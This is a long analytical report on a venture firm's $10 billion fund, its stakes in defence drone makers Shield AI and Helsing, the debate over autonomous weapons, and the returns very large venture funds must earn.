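Disruptive owns stakes in two large defence companies, Shield AI in San Diego and Helsing in Munich. On 5 November 2026, nine days after news of the fund's close, Shield AI announced a $1 billion funding round co-led by Disruptive. This may become the new fund's first investment, but it is unclear whether Disruptive will invest through the fund or a special-purpose vehicle (SPV). The round values Shield AI at $28.8 billion, around 50 times the 2026 revenue the company forecast before its latest acquisitions.

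Both companies build drones that can keep working when an enemy jams their signals. The table shows their main aircraft. The V-BAT and X-BAT prices come from Jeans's Reuters investigation, *Drone crashes and severed fingers* (2026), and the HX-2 price from Investor.bg's account of a New York Times visit to Helsing's factory.

| Aircraft | Company | Job | Approximate price | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
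| V-BAT | Shield AI | Surveillance | $1 million | In service |
| X-BAT | Shield AI | Pilotless fighter jet | $30 million | First full-scale prototype |
| HX-2 | Helsing | One-way attack drone | €17,500 | In use in Ukraine, on trial in Germany |
| CA-1 Europa | Helsing | Pilotless combat aircraft | Unknown | First flight due in early 2027 |

### How Hivemind flies without GPS or radio

Most drones use GPS to find their position and a radio link to receive instructions and send back pictures. Russian jammers in Ukraine disrupt these signals, causing drones to drift off course or crash, as Mathews (2025) described in *Shield AI took its drones from the ‘Batcave’ to the battlefield*. Shield AI's Hivemind software instead pilots the aircraft from on board.

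Suppose a V-BAT is looking for a missile launcher 60 miles away when it loses both signals. Shield AI does not publish Hivemind's full design, so the first two steps below describe how such systems generally work.

1. The software estimates the drone's position from its last reliable GPS reading, using motion sensors that record every turn and change of speed. Small errors add up. If the estimated speed is wrong by one metre a second, the position is wrong by 3.6 kilometres after an hour.
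2. It corrects the estimate by matching roads, rivers and buildings in the camera's view to a stored map. This is harder in cloud or over open sea.
3. It combines data from infrared cameras, radar and receivers that pick up enemy signals into a model of the surroundings.
4. It changes the route if necessary. An ordinary autopilot follows the route it had at take-off, but Hivemind can avoid an obstacle or a no-fly zone, according to Shield AI (2026).
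5. It continues the search. If the drone finds the launcher, it still has to report it, either over a link that gets through the jamming or after it leaves the jammed area.

The first V-BATs that Shield AI sent to Ukraine did not have Hivemind and could not cope with the jamming. Its engineers spent about eight months adding the software. In summer 2024 the new version flew for two days against seven jammers, then went on a 60-mile mission through jammed airspace. It found a Russian anti-aircraft missile system, which Ukrainian forces hit with a rocket.

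Fortune reviewed Ukrainian documents showing that both tests succeeded. These documents are better evidence than Shield AI's own count of more than 200 targets found in 2025. The Next Web's *Shield AI raises $2 billion to scale its autonomous combat pilot Hivemind* reports that V-BATs flew more than 130 missions in Ukraine between June 2024 and spring 2026, or only about six a month. Hivemind has therefore worked in a real war, but not yet on a large scale.

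### Shield AI's customers and revenue

Brandon Tseng, a former Navy SEAL, founded Shield AI in 2015 with his brother Ryan and Andrew Reiter. Their first product, a small drone called Nova, searched buildings before soldiers went in. The Pentagon had little money for small drones, so in 2021 the company bought the maker of the V-BAT, a nine-foot-tall drone that can take off vertically from a ship and fly for 13 hours.

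Shield AI's customers include the US Coast Guard and Marines, the Netherlands, Japan, Romania and Egypt. On most US military contracts, the company operates the aircraft itself and charges for the service. It also licenses Hivemind to Singapore and South Korea for use in their own systems.

Shield AI's revenue was about $300 million in 2025, $100 million below its target. The company forecast growth of more than 80% in 2026, to at least $540 million (Mathews, 2026, *Defense startup Shield AI is projecting more than $540 million in revenue*). That would be a sharp acceleration, since revenue was already $267 million in 2024 according to Sacra's *Shield AI*, although the yearly figures may cover overlapping periods.

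Shield AI's next target is $1 billion in annual revenue by 2028. Its factory near Dallas builds 200 V-BATs a year, which would sell for about $200 million, so the company needs much higher production or another source of income. Hivemind brought in about 30% of revenue in the year to March 2025, and the company wants to raise that to half. In late 2025 it was working with eight of the Pentagon's 25 main contractors, but mostly on demonstrations that earned little.

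The X-BAT will come too late for the 2028 target, because production is due to start in 2029. The jet stands on its tail to take off, so it does not need a runway. Shield AI showed the first full-scale prototype in November 2026 and plans to test the engine, then hang the aircraft from a crane, and then let it fly freely, according to The Vanguard USA's *Shield AI rolls out first full-scale X-BAT 001 prototype*. Earlier tail-sitting combat aircraft had serious engineering problems, and the X-BAT had not yet demonstrated vertical flight when TechRadar's *US Navy could see first VTOL X-BAT UAV* (2026) came out.

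An April 2026 pitch document seen by Reuters put the cost of developing four prototypes at $1.3 billion. The Navy has since committed $200 million, which Shield AI has to match. Gary Steele, the chief executive, said in November that the company would probably raise more than $1 billion for X-BAT production in early 2027. Shield AI is therefore likely to ask its investors for more money.

### Crashes and injuries

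During a US Navy drill in April 2024, a V-BAT tipped over and a serviceman who tried to catch it lost the tips of three fingers. Navy investigators found that Shield AI's emergency instructions were inadequate and that its training for such accidents lacked practical exercises. The V-BAT stopped flying for two weeks, and several customers delayed purchases. Shield AI blamed the accident for missing its revenue target, and CFO Dive reported that the accident also pushed back the date when the company expected to make a profit.

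Shield AI then added warnings and a way to launch and land the aircraft without anyone standing nearby. But on 12 May 2026, a V-BAT propeller severed two fingers of a Romanian Navy official and fractured a third during training off Texas. Shield AI said that somebody had broken its safety procedures and that the aircraft was not defective. Romania was still investigating in June and had kept its $30 million contract with the company.

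Jeans also found that more than 50 of about 200 upgraded V-BATs in Shield AI's own fleet had crashed beyond repair in 18 months. At the sale price, those aircraft were worth about $50 million. Shield AI did not comment on those crashes but said customers had experienced only ten "operational mishaps" since early 2025. Both figures may be right, because a company takes more risks in testing than its customers do in normal use. Without the customers' flight hours, it is hard to tell how safe the aircraft is in service.

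Jacob Miller, a former product manager, made more serious allegations in a whistleblower complaint. He said Shield AI told the Greek military a V-BAT was flying autonomously when a person was piloting it, and that the company removed unfavourable information from accident reports. Miller is also suing Shield AI, which says his claims lack merit. The outcome could affect the X-BAT, which would use the same flight controls as the V-BAT, according to a company presentation seen by Reuters.

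### From $12.7 billion to $28.8 billion

Disruptive has backed Shield AI since at least 2022. In March 2026 it joined a $1.5 billion round that valued the company at $12.7 billion, including the new cash. Shield AI (2026) announced that the private equity firm Advent led the round with JPMorganChase, and that funds managed by Blackstone put in another $500 million for shares with a fixed return. Shield AI used some of the money to buy Aechelon, which makes simulators for training pilots and testing autonomous aircraft. The financing and the purchase had closed by late June.

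By September, Shield AI was discussing a valuation of at least $20 billion, according to The Information's *Defense Startup Shield AI in Talks*. In November it agreed to buy Echodyne, whose radars detect drones, for up to $5.3 billion. Stanciuc (2026), in *Shield AI buys radar maker Echodyne for $5.3B at a $28.8B valuation*, lists three sources of money for the purchase:

- $1 billion in new shares, in the round that Disruptive is co-leading with Innovation X Capital
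- $1 billion of "structured equity", or shares with special terms, from Blackstone funds
- $500 million of debt from JPMorgan

The $28.8 billion valuation probably covers the combined company, because the investors pay only if the Echodyne purchase closes. Echodyne would then account for as much as a third of the $16.1 billion increase since March.

Existing shareholders have still made large paper gains. Shield AI will owe $4.8 billion when the purchase closes, $2.3 billion more than the new financing. If it pays the difference in shares, the shares that existed before the deal would be worth roughly $25 billion, about twice the March valuation.

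This does not show that an outside buyer would pay the same price. Disruptive and Innovation X were already shareholders, and a higher price makes their earlier investments look better. If Disruptive invests through the new fund, the fund's limited partners will pay a price that also raises the reported value of Disruptive's older vehicles. Other investors joined the round and may have checked the price, but The Vanguard USA's *Shield AI buys Echodyne radar maker for $5.3 billion* names only Advent, which was also already a shareholder.

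Disruptive's share of the round must be less than $1 billion because other investors are taking part. An investment of $500 million, for example, would buy about 1.7% of the company. The purchase should close in early 2027, which would fit Disruptive's plan to make one investment every ten weeks.

### Helsing's drones in Ukraine

Gundbert Scherf, Torsten Reil and Niklas Köhler founded Helsing in 2021 to supply AI to European militaries. Its Altra software combines information from drones, radar, satellites and cameras into one picture of the battlefield. According to Sacra, Helsing has a contract worth at least €100 million with Saab's German arm to add AI to the Eurofighter's electronic warfare system, which detects and disrupts enemy signals.

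Its best-known product is the HX-2, a 12-kilogram loitering munition, which is a drone that flies around an area looking for a target and destroys itself in the attack. The HX-2 can travel 100 kilometres and carry a warhead of up to four kilograms. It can navigate without satellite signals by comparing camera images with maps, according to Censor.NET's *Germany scales up production and supplies Ukraine with drones*.

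Helsing first supplied Ukraine with the HF-1, a simpler drone made with a Ukrainian company. It agreed to deliver 4,000 HF-1s in 2024 and announced an order for 6,000 HX-2s in early 2025. DroneXL (2026) reported that the HF-1 drew criticism in Ukraine for its performance and price. By November 2025 Helsing had delivered about half of the HF-1s, and around 40% of those were still in storage. By then the governments had switched the rest of the contract to the HX-2.

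The HX-2 also had a difficult start. Trud's *Украйна спира разширяването на поръчките за дронове на Helsing* summarises a Bloomberg report based on a German defence ministry presentation and people familiar with the matter. According to the report, the drones had trouble taking off, lacked some planned AI features and lost contact with their operators because of jamming. Ukraine put off further orders, and Germany, which pays for the drones, did not plan to buy more until Ukraine showed interest. Helsing disputed the criticism and said Ukrainian forces had approved the HX-2 for the front.

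Deutsche Welle reporters later watched a Ukrainian unit use the drone near Pokrovsk. According to Fakti.bg's *German drones for Ukraine*, it did not take off immediately, which one soldier said had happened before, and bad weather then ended the mission. On the next flight it hit a Russian truck. Soldiers told the broadcaster that the HF-1 had also had problems at first but improved after Helsing responded to their complaints, eventually hitting more than half its targets on that part of the front.

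Helsing has since claimed a success rate of about 70% for the HX-2. At €17,500 a drone, that would be €25,000 per successful mission, a low price for destroying a truck full of ammunition and a very low one for a tank. But Helsing told Deutsche Welle that the HX-2 had not yet seen enough combat for a proper assessment, so the 70% figure is tentative.

At that price, the whole order for 6,000 HX-2s would bring in about €105 million. Helsing nevertheless raised $1.8 billion in July 2026 at an $18 billion valuation. Dragoneer led the round, and White & Case, a law firm that advised two of the investors, listed Disruptive among the participants. Großwald reported that Helsing had been expected to raise $1.2 billion at the same valuation, so demand increased the size of the round. Some of the money will go to the CA-1 Europa, which Helsing hopes to have in service around 2029.

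Helsing's backers have also attracted protests. Spotify co-founder Daniel Ek invested early in Helsing through his firm Prima Materia, which led a €600 million round in June 2025. Deerhoof, Xiu Xiu, King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard and later Massive Attack moved to take their music off Spotify because they did not want to be linked to weapons. Helsing replied that its technology was only for European defence and for Ukraine. A year after the Prima Materia round, it raised more than twice as much in a single round. The protesters could pressure Spotify, which depends on musicians and listeners, but had little influence over Helsing, which sells to governments.

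### From a trial contract to a budget line

Helsing and Shield AI both won trials early on, but a trial pays for very little. A defence startup needs a government to put its product into the regular budget. In the US, this usually means the product becomes a programme of record, the stage Disruptive hoped the companies in its 2023 defence investment vehicle would reach.

Suppose a startup with 100 employees makes a sensor that detects drones and spends $2 million a month. The US Army pays it $3 million for a six-month trial, which ends successfully in March 2027. The soldiers want 500 sensors, but their unit has no money for them. The Army prepares its budget requests about two years ahead, so the first realistic chance of funding is in the financial year that starts in October 2028.

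The startup then has to survive for 18 months, which costs $36 million, or 12 times what it earned from the trial. People in the industry call this gap the "valley of death". It may last longer, because Congress often passes budgets late, and temporary budgets passed in the meantime usually block new programmes.

Money is only one reason startups fail at this stage. The officer who wanted the sensor may move to another job. The Army may decide it needs a sensor that works with its existing radios, or ask a large contractor to build something similar. A startup with a good product can still run out of cash before anyone can buy the product in quantity.

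The Pentagon can buy faster through Other Transaction Authority agreements, which avoid many of the usual purchasing rules and can lead directly from a prototype to production. Somebody still has to find the money, but a startup can save months or years on the contract.

Joining a programme that already has money also helps. In February 2026 the US Air Force chose Hivemind for development work on its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, pilotless jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. Shield AI (2026) announced that the Air Force awarded a production contract for the software four months later. This contract is the strongest evidence so far that Hivemind can become a regular product. However, the Air Force buys the software separately from the aircraft to keep suppliers competing, so Shield AI could lose the work to a competitor with better software.

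Large contract figures can be misleading. Shield AI has a Coast Guard contract with a ceiling of $198 million, but the Coast Guard could order far less. The same is true of a Navy arrangement worth up to $800 million, under which Shield AI has to compete for each order.

There is a similar gap in Germany's purchase of the HX-2. The German military awarded Helsing an initial €269 million deal in February 2026, with options that could have raised the total to €1.46 billion. Parliament's budget committee then capped spending at €1 billion per manufacturer and required further approvals.

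In November the HX-2 and a competing drone from the German startup Stark passed tests with live warheads. *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026) notes that the procurement office did not say how many shots it fired or how many hit. The army wants to start equipping its brigade in Lithuania in 2027. Firm orders for the HX-2 so far cover only the qualification stage, according to *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (Großwald, 2026). Helsing therefore cannot yet count on most of the €1 billion.

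### High prices and the predicted shake-out

Venture firms invested a record $19.8 billion in defence technology across 262 deals in the first quarter of 2026, according to PitchBook figures cited in *Defense tech could be entering its awkward teenage years* (Garfinkle, 2026). That was up from $5.7 billion two years earlier, and most of the growth had come by early 2025, when the figure was about $17 billion.

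Lazarus (2026), in *Anduril’s Trae Stephens says defense tech is headed for a shakeout*, gives a total of $17.9 billion for the whole of 2025, barely more than PitchBook's figure for its first quarter. The two totals probably use different definitions of a defence company. Both show strong growth, and large investments continued after March. Anduril, the largest of the new American defence companies, raised $5 billion in May. That round, Helsing's and Shield AI's pending one total $7.8 billion.

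Prices have risen along with the amounts. The next table compares valuations with annual revenue.

| Company or group | Valuation | Annual revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stage defence startups | Varies | Varies | 17 to 50, sometimes more |
| Mid-stage startups, according to Stephens | Varies | Varies | 50 to 200 |
| Anduril, May 2026 | $61 billion | Just over $2 billion in 2025 | About 30 |
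| Shield AI, March 2026 | $12.7 billion | About $300 million in 2025 | About 42 |
| Shield AI, using its 2026 forecast | $12.7 billion | At least $540 million | Up to 24 |
| Established defence industry, according to Stephens | Varies | Varies | 2 to 2.5 |

Trae Stephens, Anduril's co-founder and a partner at the venture firm Founders Fund, thinks most of these startups will fail. He told Lazarus that investors are pricing the market as if it could support 20 companies like Anduril, but he expects only "a couple of new credible players". He also thinks founders are too proud to sell for less than their last valuation, so they will keep going until the money runs out.

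A startup with $20 million in revenue is worth $1 billion if investors value it at 50 times revenue. At 2.5 times revenue, it would need sales of $400 million to justify the same valuation. Reaching that would take more than four years if revenue doubled every year, and more than seven if it grew by 50% a year. Few companies that depend on government budgets can grow that quickly for that long.

Stephens has an obvious interest in telling investors that Anduril's smaller competitors are overpriced. But Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, also sees a bit of a bubble and has warned that high valuations create expectations that are hard to meet. His warning applies to Anduril too, which is some reason to take both men seriously.

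Investors reply that military budgets are rising and will shift towards drones and software. Brandon Tseng told Mathews that countries around the world are modernising their forces and that the US is pressing its allies to spend more. NATO members agreed in 2025 to raise defence and related spending to 5% of GDP by 2035. Sacra reports that the Pentagon committed $9.4 billion to autonomous drones for its 2026 financial year. The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital, which finances companies important to national security, is asking for more than $20 billion for 2027.

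Higher budgets make it more likely that some startups will become large companies, but they do not justify any particular price. At 2.5 times revenue, Shield AI would need $11.5 billion in annual sales to be worth $28.8 billion, which is more than the Pentagon's total 2026 commitment to autonomous drones. That multiple is probably too low, because Shield AI can also sell abroad and investors may keep paying higher multiples for software companies than for tank makers. The next table shows what the company would be worth under more generous assumptions.

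| Shield AI's annual revenue | At 2.5 times revenue | At 10 times | At 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $2.5 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| $3 billion | $7.5 billion | $30 billion | $60 billion |
| $5 billion | $12.5 billion | $50 billion | $100 billion |

If Shield AI reaches its $1 billion revenue target on time, investors who buy ordinary shares at the November price will still lose money unless the company is valued at at least 29 times revenue or so. If revenue reached $3 billion and the company were valued at 10 times that, they would roughly break even, ignoring any new shares it issues. Disruptive could be right that Shield AI will survive a shake-out and still earn very little from its latest investment. The share price could fall much further before Disruptive lost money on its earlier purchases.

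### The dispute over autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that, once switched on, chooses and attacks targets without further human action. Helsing and Shield AI both say that people decide whether to strike. On the HX-2, the software suggests a target and the drone attacks it after the pilot confirms. Shield AI is adding Hivemind to LUCAS, a cheap American attack drone, so that one operator can direct a swarm. Shield AI (2026) says that humans will remain in control of strike decisions.

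Human control is weakest when jamming cuts a drone's radio link, and the companies promote their drones' ability to operate in those conditions. If an attack drone loses its link before the pilot has confirmed a target, it must either abandon the attack or select a target without the pilot's approval. If the pilot confirmed just before the link failed, the drone can continue, but nobody can stop it if a school bus pulls up beside the target.

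Supporters argue that these weapons deter attacks because a country that can launch thousands of cheap drones is harder to invade, even if it cannot afford many fighter jets. Shield AI told Shephard's *Eurosatory 2026* that buying and running an X-BAT would cost about a tenth as much as a modern stealth fighter, although it has not yet built one that can fight. Supporters also fear that an army whose drones stop working under jamming would lose to one whose drones keep working.

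Soldiers' safety is a more immediate argument. Nova went into dangerous buildings before soldiers did, and an X-BAT can attack a missile site without risking a pilot. Some supporters think software could also protect civilians, since it does not get tired, frightened or angry.

Critics worry about who would be responsible for a mistake. Suppose an HX-2 destroys an ambulance that its software has labelled a military truck. The pilot trusted the label, the commander never saw the target and the engineers did not intend the error. Criminal law usually requires intent or recklessness, so convicting anyone might be impossible. Human Rights Watch made this argument in its 2015 report *Mind the Gap*.

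They also doubt that human confirmation always amounts to control. If one operator supervises 30 drones and each proposes a target within the same two minutes, the operator has four seconds for each decision and will probably approve most of what the software suggests. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and for limits on the rest.

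The case for autonomous navigation is much stronger than the case for autonomous attack. A drone that can navigate through jamming protects soldiers and helps deter an invasion, even if it has to return when nobody can approve a strike. Supporters of autonomous attack can fairly reply that requiring human approval would make attack drones useless in some of the battles where an army needs them most. Whether autonomous attack is worth the risk depends on how often the software misidentifies targets, and there is little public evidence on that. Germany did not publish the HX-2's hit rate, and if Miller's allegations are true, even Shield AI's customers may not have had reliable information.

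### New rules and a new Pentagon command

After 13 years of discussing autonomous weapons at the UN, governments agreed in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to start drafting international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to prepare a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The US had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also opposes binding rules.

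The decision should have little effect on sales before late 2028. After that, the effect depends largely on the rules. If they require a person to approve each target, Helsing could still sell the HX-2 as it works now. It might even benefit, because German lawmakers were once reluctant to buy armed drones and could find it easier to approve weapons that meet an international standard. But Helsing would have trouble selling a version that attacks without a radio link, at least to governments that accept the rules.

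Shield AI's V-BAT mainly does surveillance, so the rules would hardly affect it. They would affect the X-BAT and the LUCAS swarm more, especially in sales to European allies. The Pentagon might not accept the same limits. Its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not always require a person to approve each strike. Shield AI might then need one version of its software for the US and another for stricter countries, which would raise its testing costs.

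The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone efforts together. An internal memo of 30 November 2026 sets a target of 1 October 2027 for it to begin work, DefenseScoop reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The command could help startups get from prototypes to production contracts, since its drone mission gives it a strong reason to push for drone funding. It will have more influence if it can buy equipment itself, as US Special Operations Command can.

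Shield AI would probably gain more from this than Helsing, which sells mainly to European governments. A single command might also choose one supplier when the separate services would have chosen several, and officers may delay purchases while they work out who is in charge. If the command opens on time, the first budget it can shape from the start will probably be the one that begins in October 2029, the year Shield AI plans to start producing the X-BAT.

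## Other very large funds and what this one must earn

Disruptive's fund is about as large as the one Thrive Capital raised in February 2026. If Disruptive buys into ten companies at a valuation of $20 billion each, they will have to be worth about $706 billion in total for it to triple its money. The largest sale of a venture-backed startup so far was for $60 billion, so most of that value would probably have to come from stock market listings.

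### Three competitors

Josh Kushner founded Thrive in 2009. His latest fund, Thrive X, exceeds $10 billion, with $1 billion for early-stage companies and $9 billion for growth, according to Proskauer (2026), the law firm that advised on it. Andreessen Horowitz, a Silicon Valley firm, announced more than $15 billion in January but split it between several funds. Horowitz (2026), in *Why Are We Here?*, lists $6.75 billion for growth. That portion competes most directly with Disruptive's fund and is about a third smaller.

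Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's firm, raised $6 billion in May to invest in later-stage companies. Its managers and staff supplied $1.5 billion of that, according to Bloomberg Government's *Thiel’s Founders Fund Raises $6 Billion in Its Largest-Ever Haul* (2026). If the fund lost half its money, they would lose $750 million, which gives them a strong reason to be careful. Disruptive has not published how much of its fund comes from Davis and his staff.

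| | Disruptive | Thrive | Andreessen Horowitz | Founders Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised in 2026 | $10 billion | Just over $10 billion | Just over $15 billion | $6 billion |
| Stage | Late | $1 billion early, $9 billion growth | All stages | Late |
| People | About 30 staff | Five investment partners | Several hundred staff | Not given |
| Companies | About 10 in the fund | About 12 new ones a year | Not given | Seven in its previous growth fund |
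| Total assets managed | About $20 billion | About $50 billion | $106 billion | Not given |

A Bloomberg article republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026) gives the figures for Thrive's assets and the number of new companies it invests in each year. *Big Wins for Two of Venture's Most Envied Firms* (Renbarger and Newcomer, 2026) gives the number of partners as five, including Kushner. Disruptive's small staff is therefore not unusual for a firm that makes a few large investments, although Thrive also employs engineers and other specialists to help its companies.

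Founders Fund is the closest match. It spent its previous $4.6 billion growth fund in under a year, with an average investment of about $600 million, according to Dina (2026). At that average, its new fund would hold ten companies, the same number as Disruptive's.

The previous fund was even more concentrated than the average suggests. It put $1.25 billion into Anthropic at a $350 billion valuation and $1 billion into Anduril, according to Shopifreaks' *Peter Thiel’s Founders Fund raises $6B for its largest-ever fund* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg. The Anthropic investment was 27% of the fund, and the other five companies received an average of about $390 million each. When Anthropic listed in November, its valuation was about 4.3 times the one at which Founders Fund had invested. If new shares had diluted the stake by 15% by then, it would have been worth about $4.6 billion, as much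 as the whole fund.

Thrive avoids investing in companies that compete with each other. Disruptive is less strict, since it owns stakes in both Shield AI and Helsing. Investing in competitors can cause legal trouble for a firm that has seats on their boards. The Justice Department is investigating Andreessen Horowitz because its partners sit on the boards of two competitors, Databricks and Fivetran, according to Newcomer's *Two Huge Exits Show the Power of a16z’s Megafund Model*. Disruptive usually avoids board seats, so it is less likely to have this problem.

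### What they have returned

All three firms have excellent results on paper. They have paid out much less in cash, at least from their recent funds.

In a letter to investors this summer, Thrive valued its 2022 fund at 10.5 times the money invested, before fees. But the last Thrive fund to return meaningful cash dates from 2016, according to Newcomer's *Thrive Capital Finds its Lane as a New Kind of Venture Investor*. By June 2025, that fund had returned 2.4 times its investors' money in cash, after fees, according to a Thrive slide deck cited in *SCOOP* (Newcomer, 2026). Thrive had paid its investors $4.3 billion across all its funds by the same date.

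Thrive has probably received some more cash since then. It was an investor in the security company Wiz, which Google finished buying for $32 billion in March. *Thrive Capital's first investor letter* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Thrive is also selling part of its OpenAI stake. It has sold at a good time before. In 2021, when startup prices were very high, it paid its investors a large amount and made fewer new investments, then bought heavily after prices fell.

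Andreessen Horowitz's first fund, $300 million in 2009, returned six times its money in cash. Most of the funds the firm raised after 2016 had returned little by the end of 2024. In August 2026, SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the coding startup Cursor, and Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many AI models, for about $8 billion. Newcomer reported that Andreessen Horowitz had invested about $320 million in the two companies and that its stakes were worth over $8 billion, about 25 times what it had invested.

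This is an excellent result, but $8 billion is less than 8% of what the firm manages. SpaceX also paid for Cursor in its own shares, so Andreessen Horowitz's investors get cash only when somebody sells those shares. The firm first invested in both startups when they were small, which Disruptive cannot do with cheques of $1 billion.

Founders Fund invested about $600 million in SpaceX over nearly 20 years, and the stake was worth more than $50 billion at the listing price (Dina, 2026, *Founders Fund's SpaceX stake is now worth over $50bn*). Brian Singerman, a former partner, has said that the firm would no longer exist if SpaceX had failed (鲍, *如果SpaceX失败，这个基金就不存在了*). He also dismissed portfolio management as nonsense and argued for putting as much money as possible into the best companies. His argument is easy to believe now that SpaceX has succeeded, partly because investors whose similar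 bets failed are rarely interviewed.

Disruptive says it has returned $6 billion on $1.9 billion, which is a good multiple and apparently includes a lot of cash. But that took the firm 14 years, and tripling the new fund would mean returning $30 billion.

### How much money is going into venture funds

US venture firms raised $66.1 billion for new funds in 2025, their weakest year since 2017, according to Axios' *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion for new funds* (2026). They had raised $101.3 billion in 2024 and nearly $223 billion at the peak in 2022. Fundraising fell mainly because investors wanted cash back from old funds before they committed to new ones.

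The full-year total for 2026 will almost certainly be higher, but it will not be available until January. The four firms in the table have together raised about $41 billion, 62% of what the whole industry raised in 2025. Even Benchmark, which had kept its early-stage funds to about $425 million for two decades, raised $2 billion, including $1.25 billion for its first growth fund (Dina, 2026, *Benchmark breaks its own rule with a $2bn raise*).

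Horowitz wrote that his firm's $15 billion was over 18% of the US venture money raised in 2025. It would be 23% of the total that Axios gave, but Axios used preliminary data, so Horowitz may have had a higher total.

Funds of more than $500 million made up 6.7% of venture funds over the past four years but raised over 52% of the capital, according to PitchBook figures in *Founders Fund, General Catalyst & Spark Capital Crave Even Bigger War Chests* (Renbarger and Dotan, 2026). The average fund in this group was about 15 times as large as the average fund outside it.

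AI companies received roughly two-thirds of the money that investors put into US startups in 2025, according to PitchBook. Their share is probably higher in 2026, because OpenAI alone has raised $122 billion this year, almost twice what all US venture funds raised in 2025. This is possible because much of the money in the largest AI rounds comes from technology companies, sovereign wealth funds and other investors outside venture capital.

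### Tripling the money

Suppose Disruptive pays $1 billion for new shares in a company at a post-money valuation of $20 billion, which buys 5%. Over the next few years the company issues more shares to other investors and employees. If this dilutes existing shareholders by 15%, Disruptive's stake falls to 4.25%. For that stake to be worth $3 billion, the company has to be worth $70.6 billion.

So the company's valuation has to grow to about 3.5 times the original for Disruptive to triple its money. That multiple is the same at any starting valuation, but the required exit gets harder to imagine as the starting valuation rises.

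| Valuation when Disruptive invests | Stake for $1 billion | Stake after dilution | Exit needed to triple the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 10% | 8.5% | $35.3 billion |
| $20 billion | 5% | 4.25% | $70.6 billion |
| $50 billion | 2% | 1.7% | $176.5 billion |
| $100 billion | 1% | 0.85% | $352.9 billion |

At Shield AI's latest valuation of $28.8 billion, the exit would have to be about $102 billion.

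Ten investments rarely all do equally well. Suppose five of the companies return half the money invested in them and four return double. The five return $2.5 billion and the four return $8 billion, for a total of $10.5 billion. For the fund to reach $30 billion, the tenth company has to return $19.5 billion. Disruptive owns 4.25% of that company, so the company has to be worth about $459 billion. Its value would have to grow by 87% a year to reach that from $20 billion in five years.

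The next table compares this with other outcomes, before fees, if Disruptive invests $1 billion in each company at a $20 billion valuation.

| Results of the ten investments | Multiple for the fund | Largest exit needed |
|---|---|---|
| All ten return 3x | 3x | $70.6 billion |
| Two return 0.5x, four 2x, three 4x and one 9x | 3x | $212 billion |
| Five return 0.5x, four 2x and one 19.5x | 3x | $459 billion |
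| Five return 0.5x, four 2x and one 9.5x | 2x | $224 billion |
| Five return 0.5x, four 2x and one 3x | 1.35x | $70.6 billion |

In each of the first three rows, the ten companies are worth $706 billion in total, because $30 billion is 4.25% of $706 billion. For investors to keep three times their money after a 20% carry, the total would have to be about $824 billion, and management fees would raise it further.

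Avoiding losses helps a lot. In the second row, where only two companies lose money, the best one needs to be worth less than half as much as in the third row. The second row is probably closer to what Disruptive hopes for, since established companies fail less often than new ones. But the fund still needs one exit of more than $200 billion and three others of about $94 billion.

SpaceX and Anthropic are the only American startups to have listed at more than $459 billion. Facebook, one of the most successful startups ever, listed at $104 billion in 2012.

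### Whether investors need 3x

Singerman argued that a fund that only triples its money in 10 to 12 years trails the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Tripling over 12 years is a return of 9.6% a year, close to the long-run average for US shares. Tripling over five years, a more likely period for a late-stage fund like Disruptive's, is an excellent return of about 25% a year.

The limited partners of very large funds may also accept lower returns. Kyle Harrison of the venture firm Contrary told Renbarger and Dotan that investors in funds of $5 billion to $10 billion want somewhere to put $300 million or $400 million a year, and are not hoping for five or ten times their money. Will Quist of Slow Ventures compared these funds to the Russell 2000, an index of about 2,000 smaller US companies, because many companies that would once have been in such an index now stay private.

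Doubling their money in five years, a return of about 15% a year, might well satisfy these investors. For that, Disruptive's ten companies would need to be worth $471 billion in total. But Quist's comparison doesn't fit Disruptive well, because a fund with ten companies can do far better or worse than an index of 2,000. An investor who wants the private version of an index would be better off with a fund like Andreessen Horowitz's.

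### Whether larger funds earn less

Research on whether larger funds earn higher returns is mixed. *Private Equity Performance* (2005), by Steven Kaplan and Antoinette Schoar, studied 746 private equity funds, most of them venture funds, using data from 1980 to 2001. It compared each fund's returns after fees with what the same money would have earned in the S&P 500. The average venture fund returned 96 cents for every dollar the index would have returned. Weighted by fund size, the average was $1.21, so larger venture funds did better.

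But they also found that a firm's returns tended to fall when it raised a larger fund. Both findings can be true, because good managers attract more money and then find the larger sum harder to invest well. The second is more relevant to Disruptive, which is trying to invest $10 billion in two years after making its name with much smaller sums.

In 2012 the Kauffman Foundation, a US charity that had invested in about 100 venture funds over 20 years, reported that only four of its 30 funds with more than $400 million had beaten an index of small listed companies. These are one investor's results, and many of the funds invested around the dotcom crash.

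A large firm may also spread its attention too thinly. Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes, Ludovic Phalippou and Oliver Gottschalg studied about 7,500 private equity investments over four decades in *Giants at the Gate* (2015). The median investment earned 36% a year before fees when a firm held very few investments at once, and 16% when it held very many. Disruptive does well on this measure because it wants only about ten new companies. However, the study is mainly about buyouts, where fund managers control the company and their attention probably matters more.

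In more recent data from Carta, whose software keeps shareholder records for startups, large venture funds from recent years were ahead of all other groups, according to Newcomer's *Big Guns Including Bezos & Blackstone Join the AI Transformation Fray*. These gains are still on paper, though, and AI valuations have risen very quickly in the past few years, so the funds' results may be quite different once they have sold their shares.

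None of this research covers late-stage funds of $10 billion. Size hurts early-stage funds because a small startup can use only a limited amount of money, so a large fund has to invest in more companies or pay higher prices. Disruptive avoids having to invest in more companies by choosing ones that need $1 billion, but it still has to compete on price with Thrive, Founders Fund and others that also need to invest billions.

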